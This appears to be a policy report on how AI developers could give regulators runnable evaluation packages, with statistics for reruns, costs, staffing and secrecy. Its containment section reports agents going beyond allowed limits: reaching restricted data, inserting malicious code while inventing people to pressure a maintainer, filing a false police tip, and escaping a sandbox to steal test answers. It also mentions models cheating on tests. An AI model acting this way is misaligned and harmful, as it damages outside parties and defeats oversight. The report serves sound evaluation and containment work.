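Eisai relied on both judgments in 2025, when NICE's draft guidance rejected lecanemab, its newer Alzheimer's drug. Patients receive lecanemab by infusion, and much depended on the cost of each infusion to the NHS. Eisai based its estimate on the cost of simple chemotherapy. NHS England, which would be paying, gave a much higher estimate, and the committee settled on £432 per infusion. Eisai had repeatedly asked how NHS England reached its figures, and received an explanatory document four working days before the committee's third and last meeting.

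In a letter to NICE, Eisai (2025) argued that the committee should not rely on figures that nobody could test when more transparent ones were available. It cited two cases as Court of Appeal decisions, but the second, the Servier ruling on disclosure, came from the High Court. The Court of Appeal's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010) dealt only with how NICE had treated some trial data. NICE's director in charge of appeals was at first inclined to reject the transparency argument, reasoning that any lack of transparency was NHS England's, not NICE's.

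An appeal panel heard the case on 13 January 2026. NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) records that the panel upheld Eisai's complaint about the late document. NICE's staff had argued that the document only explained an existing estimate, and that the drug would have been too expensive on either side's figures. The panel replied that the committee had been undecided until the document arrived, and that the inconvenience of rescheduling a meeting did not outweigh fairness. The Court of Appeal had made a similar point about delay in its 2008 ruling.

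The panel dismissed the broader argument, which by the time of the hearing had become a complaint that the committee had not adequately explained why it rejected Eisai's figures. The panel accepted that NHS England had not itemised its costs, so none of the committee, its reviewers or Eisai could fully validate them. But it found the committee's reasons clear enough, and noted that any cost for a service that did not yet exist had to be an estimate. The panel therefore did not decide whether NICE may rely on a figure that nobody outside NHS England can check.

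A working model could not have settled that dispute, because it would accept any infusion cost without checking it. Anyone with the model could enter £432 or Eisai's lower figure and see how the ICER changed, which helped the committee decide where to spend its time. NICE's staff explained that they had examined the cost of a genetic test less closely, although the two estimates were £250 and £41.10, because it barely affected the result. An AI harness also has inputs of this kind, such as an estimate of how many hours a skilled person needs for each hacking task. The regulator can change the estimate and see how the result moves, but it needs the records of the people who did the tasks to find out whether the estimate is right.

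## What the package would have to contain

A runnable submission has to include everything that went into a score, plus enough instruction for someone unfamiliar with the test to run it. There are twelve items: the claim, the task data, the prompts, the model snapshot, the inference settings, the scaffold and tools, the software environment, the grader, the raw outputs, the aggregation code, the expected results and a guide for the reviewer. A developer that has run the test presumably has nearly all of these already, but it would need to collect them and save fixed copies before somebody edits a shared prompt or shuts down a server.

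Even a fully public pipeline can give different results later. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, and compared the results with the official ones question by question. For one test, no comparison was possible because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same recipe picked different questions. For another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.

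### The claim, the questions and the prompts

The package should start with the claim that the test supports, the threshold, and the result that would have proved the claim wrong. Otherwise a regulator can reproduce a score of 20% and still not know what the company meant to show. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed a "claim inventory" for conference papers that would be easy to adapt for regulators. It lists each safety claim with the material needed to check it, the version of the model tested, the test environment, the parts of the pipeline included, and what remains uncertain. In their invented example, a company claims that its model doesn't give enough help with weapons to cross a threshold. The company tested the model without an agent scaffold, so the reviewers accept the claim only for uses without one.

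Companies have not usually been this explicit. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question or gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. Practice may have improved since.

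The task data should include the questions, the answer key and, if the testers used only some of the questions, the rule for choosing them. The makers of SecBench, a benchmark audited by Berriche and colleagues, report 47,910 questions but released only 3,000, of which 661 are in English. Two honest teams could therefore report "SecBench" scores based on very different sets of questions. The answer key also needs checking. The same audit flagged 1,140 questions on which most models' answers differed from the key, and an automated checker examined 998 of them and found the key wrong on 238. Each data file also needs a checksum, a short string computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters even one letter. A checksum on the selected questions would have exposed the HELM mix-up immediately.

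It also helps to know which questions the testers used to adjust their prompts. The International Network recommends adjusting prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and reporting results only from the rest. If a company tunes its prompts on the final questions in a test of hacking skill, it will probably overstate the danger, which a regulator may not mind. But doing so in a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests makes the model look safer than it is.

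The prompts should be complete, including the markup that the server adds around a conversation. A report's one-line description of the answer format is easy to overlook. The virology test in o3's report had the model pick one answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires picking every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden a real improvement. A regulator with the prompts and the full answer key could have tried both formats.

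### The model, its settings and its tools

The package can't usually include the model, so it has to identify the snapshot precisely, explain how to query it, and list the safeguards that were active during testing. Suppose the company tested a version that answers everything, and the regulator queries the public version, which refuses a third of the questions. The regulator would get a lower score and might take it as confirmation of the company's result. Safeguards don't always lower scores, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, mentions an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two such tests. The standard would have companies report how many questions the model refused.

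Reports leave out inference settings more often than any other numbers. *Evaluation Cards* checked 50,461 public results for the minimum information needed to rerun them. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these basic fields and the developers none. Submitting code would fix much of this without extra paperwork, because each setting in the program either has a value or uses a default that a reviewer can look up. But the code may not show which company's servers ran the model, or how. Batzner and colleagues found that detail unknown or absent in 98% of the results they collected.

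For agents, the package needs the scaffold's code, the definition of every tool, and all the limits on time, tokens and tool calls. It also needs whatever the tools connect to. An agent searching the live web in November will find different pages than it would have in March, perhaps including a published solution. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention an Anthropic evaluation that avoids this by having the agent search a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents that people have verified.

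### The software, the grader and the results

"We used Inspect" does not identify which version of the program was run. Inspect is the open-source harness of the UK's AI Security Institute, which released version 0.3.285 on 25 October 2026. The notes on later changes include a fix for damaged logs that had been reading as empty, which could alter a rerun. The package should therefore contain a saved copy of the whole software environment, with the version of every library. Instructions for rebuilding the environment take up less space, but using them means downloading the components again each time, and FDA reviewers have had problems with this.

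If the grader is a program, the package needs its code. If the grader is another AI model, the package needs the grading prompt, the settings and a second snapshot, of the grader itself, that the regulator can query. Developers can easily forget this snapshot when the grader belongs to another company, which may retire it. The developer should also show how often the grader agrees with people. In the invented package that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, the grading model disagrees with human markers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. If that rate held across the full set of 2,400 prompts, about 190 verdicts would be in doubt. The company did not allow for them when it compared the score with its threshold.

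Raw outputs let a regulator re-score the test and find faults like Pythia's blank answers. The International Network wants evaluators to keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's, and to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without those labels, a regulator with six logs can't tell which five the company meant to discard, or why.

The package would have to include the aggregation code, even though it often just takes an average, because people disagree about what to divide by. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that calculate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. From identical predictions by Llama-2-7B, one program gave 5.47 because it divided by the number of tokens, and the other gave 8.79 because it divided by the number of words.

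The last two items, the expected results and the guide, are for the reviewer. The expected results should include the result for each question as well as the total, so that a reviewer who gets a different score can see which questions the two runs differ on. The guide, like the one the FDA gets with a drug trial, should give the order of the steps, the hardware needed, the likely running time and cost, and the warnings the program normally prints.

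### A small package, worked through

Take the invented test from earlier in which a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions about hacking, and the developer promises stronger safeguards at 65%. The company reports 60%. Its package might look like this:

```
quiz/
  GUIDE.md          steps, running time, normal warnings
  claim.md          "scores below 65%", with scope and reasons
  questions.jsonl   200 questions and the answer key
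  prompts.jsonl     the exact text sent for each question
  model.yaml        snapshot name, safeguards, how to get access
  settings.yaml     temperature, length limit, stop sequences
  task.py           the test, written for Inspect
  grade.py          finds the letter, marks it, totals the marks
  environment.tar   saved container with every library
  logs/final.eval   all 200 responses from the reported run
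  expected.json     the mark for each question and the total
  SHA256SUMS        checksums for the files above
```

There is no scaffold, because the model only answers questions. The reviewer checks the files, loads the container and runs three commands:

```
sha256sum -c SHA256SUMS
python grade.py logs/final.eval
inspect eval task.py --model acme/snapshot-0312 --log-dir rerun
```

The first command should print "OK" beside every file name. The second marks the stored responses again and should print exactly this on any machine:

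```
questions 200   readable 170   correct 120   score 0.600
```

If it prints anything else, the package is faulty. The reviewer can see from that line that the company counted 30 unreadable responses as wrong. A good `grade.py` would have an option to leave them out, and the reviewer can also grade them by hand from the log.

The third command, which follows the form in UK AISI's documentation, sends all 200 questions to the snapshot again and saves a new log. To do this, the container would need a small connector to the company's servers. The new score should differ from 0.600 by no more than the margin the regulator set beforehand.

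The code for a test like this can be very short. UK AISI's guide to Inspect includes a complete test of factual knowledge in about a dozen lines. It names a dataset, tells the model to answer, and has a model grade the answers. This is fine as a tutorial but would fall short as a submission, because the code runs but leaves two of the twelve items unspecified. It downloads the dataset by name without fixing a version, and it relies on the software's default grading model instead of specifying one.

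### Which tests can run elsewhere

How much of a test a regulator can run on its own machines depends mostly on how much of the test involves people or outside services.

| Type of test | What can run at the regulator | What the regulator needs besides code |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Everything except the model | Access to the snapshot |
| Written answers graded by a model | Everything except the two models | Access to both, and a sample of human marks |
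| Agent tasks in a sandbox | Tasks, scaffold and grader, on suitable machines | Software images and copies of any websites or services the agent uses |
| Expert red-teaming | Recorded attacks | The protocol, the testers' backgrounds and hours, full transcripts |
| Trials with human participants | The statistical analysis | The plan, the data on each participant, the instructions and grading records |

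Agent tests are the hardest automated tests to move. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from affecting other systems, and a realistic hacking task may need several networked machines inside that sandbox. A company that has built its sandbox around its own cloud can't just send a file. It could rebuild the sandbox in a portable form, or let the regulator's staff run the original remotely. Remote access is cheaper and keeps the original conditions, but it leaves the company in control of the machines the regulator uses to check its work.

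In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or bypass its safeguards, changing their approach as they go. Code can usefully replay their recorded attacks to check whether one that worked in March still works in November, but it can't show what a more skilled team would have found. So the records have to describe the search: who the testers were, what they knew about the safeguards, how many hours they had, what they tried without success, and what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

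Trials with human participants usually compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Nobody can rerun the participants, so the closest substitute is a package with the plan the company filed before the trial started, the method of recruiting and assigning people, the exact instructions, each participant's anonymised result, and the analysis code. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. Two of its co-authors work at the AI Office, so the idea is at least familiar there.

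When people grade the answers, McCaslin and colleagues offer a good list of what to record. It covers how many graders there were, their qualifications, how the company recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how many of them marked each answer, how often they agreed, and how they settled disagreements. The list includes similar details about the people who provide a human baseline. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out more general principles that also apply to tests that aren't automated.

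### Existing software and standards

A regulator could build on existing tools and standards, but none of them covers all twelve items. Two of these are programs that run tests. According to UK AISI, Inspect splits a test into a dataset, a method of answering and a scorer, and its log lists the model, the settings and each question with the model's output and the target answer. Commands described in UK AISI's *inspect log* convert these logs to JSON, a plain-text format that other software can read. The LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is older and widely used for question-answering benchmarks on models with downloadable weights.

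The others are documents or record formats. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The voluntary guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

| Candidate | What it records or covers | What a submission would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Model, settings, every input, output and mark, including agents' steps | The claim, the safeguards on the developer's servers, a saved environment |
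| LM Evaluation Harness | Task definitions, settings and scores, with individual answers if the user asks for them | The same, and another tool for most agent tests |
| AI 800-2 (NIST) | Good practice for automated benchmarks, including some with agents | A file format, and anything on human studies |
| Best-practice guide (International Network) | What to log, how to label versions, how to split the data | Detailed advice on agents, and any on red-teaming or human trials |
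| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | 28 reporting items, from the threat to disagreements over results | Anything executable, and areas outside chemistry and biology |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Gaps in documentation, who reported a score, whether scores are comparable | Random seeds, hardware, anything executable |
| Every Eval Ever (Batzner and colleagues) | Source, model, settings, results and, optionally, each answer | The code, the environment, and details that the original log lacked |

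These were built for different purposes, and some of their useful features would be problems in a legal filing. Every Eval Ever accepts records with most fields empty, which makes sense for a public archive meant to collect as many old results as possible. A regulator that copied the format would have to make far more of the fields compulsory. STREAM has strict requirements for explanation but no way to check it, so a company could satisfy all 28 items with a well-written report even if its grader was broken.

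The best starting point is probably a combination of Inspect's log format for the outputs, a saved container for the software, and a short document based on STREAM and the claim inventory for the parts that only a person can explain.

### A required format or the company's own software

A single required format would save reviewers a lot of time. They would know where to find the token limit in every package, and a program could reject incomplete packages within minutes. The format would also make one company's tests easier to compare with another's.

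If a company's test doesn't already use the required software, its engineers would have to rewrite the test, and the regulator would receive a new program that had never produced the reported score. The rewrite might introduce a bug or remove one unnoticed. The two perplexity programs show how much two respectable implementations can differ. The company could rerun everything in the new version and report that score instead, but this would be expensive for a long agent test, and the company would have based its safety decision on the old score.

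It therefore seems better for the regulator to specify the package's contents and log format, and to let the company choose the harness. Batzner and colleagues have written converters that turn logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness into one format, so companies can use different software and still submit comparable logs. But a converter can't supply a setting that the original program never saved. The regulator should also insist, as Finland's pricing board does for economic models, that outsiders can easily change the main settings. One documented command to start the test and one settings file would probably be enough.

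### What packaging would cost the developer

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much work it takes an AI company to make an internal evaluation run outside its own systems. This is a serious gap, because the burden on staff is one of the main objections to requiring runnable code.

The nearest figures come from Vishwarupe and colleagues, who estimate that a full claim inventory would take a paper's authors several hours and a confidential review would take a panel 40 to 60 hours per submission. These are academics' guesses about a scheme that doesn't exist yet, and they leave out most of the engineering work.

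That work might take a day or two for the 200-question quiz, if the company already uses Inspect, and months for an agent test that depends on a private cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that a company relies on 15 evaluations and an engineer needs two weeks to prepare each one. The first submission then takes 30 weeks of work. If the next model reuses the same tests and each needs two days of updating, the second submission takes six weeks. A company that trains frontier models can manage either, but the work would fall just before a release, when the same few people are busiest. McCaslin and colleagues point out that teams already run and review these tests under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

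Paperwork may be a bigger risk than engineering. *Evaluation Cards* observes that forms evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work and have not caught on, so its own system gathers most of its information automatically. A regulator could likewise take settings, versions and scores from the logs, and ask people to write only the claim, the safeguards and the guide. The package would also save the company some work later, because its own staff will want to run the old tests on the next model. Before settling the details, a regulator could ask two or three companies to package one simple test and one agent test each, and to record the hours spent.

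## How a regulator would rerun and vary the tests

A regulator with a runnable package would start with the checks that take the least effort and continue only while the claim still looked doubtful. It would read the code, re-score the stored outputs, rerun a sample of the tasks, change one setting at a time, and finally change several settings together. Most packages would probably get only the first two or three checks.

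Suppose the invented hacking test has 500 tasks instead of 100. The model solves 20% of them, the developer's threshold is still 30%, and the scaffold still stops each attempt after 30 tool calls.

### From reading the code to changing it

An engineer can read the code without access to the model, which might take a day or two for a simple test. The engineer compares the program with the written description and looks up every setting the program leaves at its default. The engineer can start with the nine settings that Berriche and colleagues checked in each benchmark: the prompt template, chat formatting, sampling settings, answer limit, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, treatment of unreadable answers and aggregation rule. For an agent test, the engineer also checks the tools and the limits on tool calls, time and memory.

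A careful reader would notice the cap of 30 calls and the grader that rejects full stops, but couldn't tell from reading alone how much either matters. They would also miss faults that appear only when the program runs, such as a hosting service that rejects every request.

Re-scoring takes very little compute when the grader is a program. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the score comes from the new grading rule, not from chance. For example, if the model found the right string in another 15 tasks but typed a full stop after it, a grader that ignores the full stop would raise the score from 20% to 23%.

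Staff should also read some of the stored outputs, starting with failed and odd-looking attempts. The best-practice guide from the International Network lists ways models cheat, such as searching for the answers online or disabling checks they would fail. A language model can scan thousands of transcripts for cheating, as long as people check a sample of its results. But stored outputs can't reveal whether a company ran the test five times and submitted only the lowest-scoring run, because the logs of that run would look normal.

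To learn more, the regulator has to query the model. It might run 20 tasks to see whether the package works, then a random 100, and compare each result with the developer's result on the same task. A large gap could mean that the developer named the wrong snapshot, reported an unusually lucky run, or relied on an internal service that the regulator doesn't have. But rerunning the developer's code repeats any mistakes in it, and a model that recognised a test and behaved differently the first time would probably do so again.

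The logs help the regulator decide which settings to change. If 120 of the failed attempts ended at the cap of 30 calls, the cap is an obvious candidate. If none did, raising it would be a waste of money. Suppose the regulator corrects the grader, tries three single changes and one combination, and gets these results:

| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| The developer's settings | 23% |
| Four times as many tokens | 24% |
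| A different scaffold | 25% |
| A cap of 100 tool calls | 27% |
| A cap of 100 tool calls and four times as many tokens | 34% |

Extra tokens alone add one point and a higher cap alone adds four, so someone who had tested only single changes would expect 28% from both together, which is under the threshold. The actual result is 34%. Each change does less alone because most long attempts still stop at the cap when only the tokens are increased, and many run out of tokens when only the cap is raised.

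Berriche and colleagues faced a similar problem when they corrected Qwen3.6's score of 0%. Removing only the stop sequence might not have raised the score much, because a low limit on answer length could still have cut the model off before it answered.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Nine settings with two values each make 512 combinations, whereas running the original settings once and then changing each setting on its own takes ten runs. The regulator should therefore concentrate on combinations in which one limit could hide the effect of another. Even then, it will not learn about settings that nobody thought to change.

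### How large a difference to accept

Before running any tests, the regulator should write down how large a difference in scores it will attribute to chance. If it decides after seeing the new score, officials' trust in the company will influence whether they treat a three-point gap as suspicious or as noise. The International Network's guide already treats preregistration, in which researchers agree on their method before collecting data, as best practice.

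A simple calculation treats the two runs as independent samples. For a score of 20% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two runs is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 5 points. If nothing has changed, 95% of reruns should score within that distance of the original.

That band would be right if each run used 500 new tasks from a large pool, but a rerun uses the same tasks, and many are so easy or so hard for the model that the result never changes. Suppose the model always solves 50 tasks, never solves 350, and solves the other 100 half the time. It will solve 100 tasks on average, or 20%, but only the 100 tasks it solves half the time can change the score between runs.

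If *p* is the model's chance of solving a task, the variance of the result on that task is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for each of the uncertain tasks and zero for the rest, so the average within-task variance is 100 × 0.25 / 500, or 0.05. The standard error of the difference is now

√(2 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.014, or 1.4 points,

and the 95% band is about 2.8 points either way.

The 2.8-point band is much better than the 5-point band at catching real problems. If the regulator's setup raised the score by five points on average, a rerun would still fall inside the 5-point band about half the time, but inside the 2.8-point band only about 6% of the time.

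To estimate the within-task variance, the developer can run the whole test twice, find the share of tasks whose results differ, and halve it. If results differ on 50 of the 500 tasks, the share is 10% and the variance is 0.05. Both runs should come from the same setup. If one came from the developer and the other from the regulator, a real difference between their setups would make more results differ and widen the band, making that difference harder to detect. If the developer has run the test only once, the regulator can pay for two runs of its own or settle for the 5-point band.

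The band's width also depends on the number of tasks and runs. With a sample of 100 tasks, it widens to 6.2 points, so the rerun would catch a badly wrong score but not a slightly wrong one. If the developer and the regulator each run all 500 tasks five times and compare averages, the band narrows to 1.2 points.

If a company submits 15 evaluations and reports every score honestly, the chance that at least one score falls outside its band is still 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 54%. The regulator could reduce that chance to 5% by widening each band to about 4.1 points. Or it could keep the narrow bands and accept that some of its questions to companies will have innocent answers.

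None of these bands accounts for faults that affect many tasks at once. If a busy server cuts off 30 attempts in the same hour, the score may fall by several points, a drop that would be almost impossible under the calculation. A regulator that gets such a result should check the server before blaming the company.

### When reasonable settings disagree

In the table of five results, the model scores below the 30% threshold four times and above it once. The average, 26.6%, is also below the threshold, but it is the wrong number to use because an attacker will use the best setup they can manage. The highest score under realistic settings therefore matters most when testing for a dangerous capability, while the lowest matters most when testing whether a model refuses harmful requests.

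A fair report of the result would give the range and name the settings that carried the score over the threshold:

The developer reported a score of 20%. Correcting a grading error raised it to 23%. Under four other settings that a realistic attacker could use, the model scored between 24% and 34%. It exceeded the 30% threshold when it had both 100 tool calls and four times the original token budget. The test therefore does not support the claim that the model is below the threshold for attackers with those resources.

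The last sentence leaves the developer a narrower claim that may still be true. The 34% matters less if the developer can show that no realistic attacker would have those resources, or that its safeguards would stop such an attacker from using the model this way.

Companies could reasonably object that a regulator with enough time will always find some setting that pushes a score over the threshold. Chance makes this worse. In the invented test, a single run has a standard error of one point. If six settings all had the same true score and each were run once, the highest result would average about 1.3 points above that score.

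Two precautions would address most of this problem. The regulator can list the settings it considers realistic beforehand and let the developer comment on the list. It can also rerun the highest-scoring setting and report the new score instead of the one that made it stand out. A setting that first scored 34% would very likely stay above the 30% threshold when rerun, but one that scored 31% might not, and the regulator should then report that the result is too close to the threshold to call.

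### Models and graders that change

To rerun or vary the tests, the regulator must still be able to query the model that the company tested. Developers update their models often and eventually stop offering old ones. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But before anyone can query a stored model, somebody has to load its weights onto suitable machines with the right software, settings and safeguards. The tested model may also be a version that the company never released, such as one with its safeguards removed.

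A snapshot can behave differently even if no one has replaced its weights. The International Network warns that providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state because of software bugs, a wrongly configured chat format, or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing power. To help detect this, the developer could run a few hundred short, harmless questions several times on the day of the original test and include the answers in the package. The regulator could then ask the same questions before each rerun. If the model's score has dropped from, say, 85% to 70%, there is no point in starting the expensive agent tasks.

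If the snapshot is no longer available, the regulator can run the package on the model's successor, which will show whether the code works and perhaps how much the cap matters. The successor's score is weak evidence of whether the original 20% was right.

If the grader is an AI model, it can change too, so the regulator needs to separate its effect on the score from the tested model's. Suppose the old grader gave the original answers 20%, and a newer grader gives the answers from a rerun 23%. The regulator should have the new grader mark the original answers too. If they now get 22%, two of the three points come from the grader and only one from the new answers, which is well within the band. Someone still has to compare both graders with human markers to find out which is right.

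### Time, money and staff

Limits on how fast the regulator can query a model may delay a rerun more than anything else. If each of the 500 tasks takes six hours and the developer allows 20 attempts at once, one run takes 150 hours, or just over six days. Ten runs with different settings take about two months. With 200 attempts at once, the ten runs would take about six days, so the Commission's right to set minimum speeds is worth using.

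The cost depends heavily on how long the tasks are. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 agent attempts on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. At that price, one run of 500 tasks costs about $920. But AISI found that some hacking tasks need tens of millions of tokens. At 50 million tokens per attempt and an assumed average price of $1 per million, the same run costs $25,000, and repeating it under ten settings costs $250,000. A law could require the developer to provide the queries for free, which would cost the developer less than the list price because it owns or rents the machines anyway.

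Raising the cap on tool calls can help only attempts that reached the old cap. The regulator could therefore rerun just the 120 tasks where that happened, once under the old cap to account for chance and once under the new one. This would take 240 attempts instead of 1,000.

Staff are probably scarcer than money. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the full team implementing the AI Act to 200. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, also called for much faster recruitment, higher pay and trips to California to find candidates, as the UK's AISI had done.

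The safety unit is still less than half that size. In June 2026, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. It also reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to access some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

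Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in August across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The two units together would then have about as many people as the chairs wanted for safety alone. Outside evaluators could do some of the work, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own team.

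The number of staff a regulator needs depends on how many packages it reruns and varies in full. Suppose ten companies each submit two models a year, with 15 evaluations per model, for a total of 300 packages. If reading and re-scoring a package takes two working days, the regulator needs about three full-time people. If rerunning and varying the tests takes another 20 days per package, it needs about 27 more people to do this for every package, which is most of the present safety unit, or about three more to do it for one in ten. These figures are guesses, and a difficult agent test could take far longer than 20 days. But if they are roughly right, a small office could read and re-score every package and fully rerun a few of them.

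The unit would need people who can repair a test environment that someone else built, which is a rarer skill than reading a safety report. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office has attracted some top technical talent, especially for the safety unit, despite its difficulty hiring.

### Keeping agents contained

An agent test can do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a local police department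 a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

AISI, a government evaluator, had already had a worse incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, which was common practice. Its security team noticed unusual traffic and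 stopped the runs within about an hour, but nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

One cause AISI found was a mistake in the prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Moving a test to new machines can easily create such mistakes. If a file goes missing or a practice server fails to start, an agent instructed to break into something may look elsewhere, so a broken package can be dangerous as well as useless.

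Agents may also fail to realise that a target is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in these tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then widened the search to 481 million and found no others of similar severity.

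Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it lists in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They suit a regulator's reruns well:

- Run the test in a sandbox with no connection except to the model, keep the access keys outside it, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
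- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision first, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false.
- Monitor the agent as it works, and end the run if it goes outside the agreed scope.

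AI agents can escape even a sealed sandbox. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and The Next Web reports that they were trying to steal the answers to their own test. The regulator should therefore isolate the machines it uses for reruns from the rest of its network, especially if that network also stores other companies' packages.

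These precautions can change the score. If the developer's agent could search the live web and the regulator's can't, the regulator's agent may score lower only because it couldn't find something useful online. Telling the agent what is out of bounds changes the prompt. If a monitor ends some runs early, the regulator has to choose how to count them, and it should do so in advance. It should also treat the contained version as a new baseline. It can then compare later variations with that baseline, even if it can't safely repeat the developer's original run.

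### What to do about a mismatch

When a rerun falls outside the band, the regulator should first ask the company to explain the difference by a fixed date, since the cause may well be the regulator's own mistake, such as a missing file or the wrong reasoning setting. It should include its logs, any changes it made to the code, and a list of the tasks on which the results differ. It should do this even when the new score makes the model look safer, because its own setup may be hiding what the model can do.

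A regulator's questions to a developer can take weeks to resolve. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked both companies about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen had disclosed these requests by mid-October, and the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Questions about a single score should be quicker to answer, but under the EU's rules the model could already be on sale while the regulator and developer discuss them.

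If the company finds a fault in its package, it should correct the score and check every other result that used the same code. A grader that rejects full stops has probably affected more than one test. The correction may change nothing important, as with the move from 20% to 23%. The regulator should treat such corrections as routine, because companies that expect punishment for every bug will be slow to report the ones they find themselves.

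Even when the code is sound, the score may depend on the choice of settings, and the company then has to make its claim with a wider margin. In the invented test, it would plan its safeguards for a model that scores 34%, or produce better evidence that attackers can't reach that score. The company also needs a wider margin when a test is too noisy, but it can narrow that margin by running the test more times.

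The regulator should reject only results that the company can't explain or won't let anyone check, such as a score that nobody can reproduce, a result whose snapshot is missing even though the company had a duty to keep it, or a run that the company picked from several without saying so. The regulator would then treat the test as if the company had never run it. Rejection wouldn't show that the model is dangerous, but the company would have to support its safety claim in some other way. If the company deliberately hid the other runs, the regulator would have good reason to look harder at the rest of the submission.

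## Protecting trade secrets, dangerous material and unseen test questions

A runnable package may contain a company's best prompts, working attack code, or test questions that become useless once a model has trained on them, so developers have good reasons not to publish it. Those reasons are mostly weaker if only a regulator bound to secrecy sees the package, but they still apply, because hackers break into public bodies and officials change jobs.

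The right protection depends on who must not see the secret. A company wants to hide its scaffold from competitors, whereas almost nobody should see the answer key to a test about making a virus more dangerous. Test questions have to stay out of training data. Some secrets don't belong to the developer. The developer may have licensed a test from an outside laboratory, or the regulator may have its own test that it wants to hide from the developer.

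### The developer's trade secrets

Competitors would probably want to see the elicitation code more than any other part of a package. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. Most evaluation packages would contain neither, but if a company gave the model extra training to bring out a dangerous skill for a test, the code for that test might show competitors how the company trains its models.

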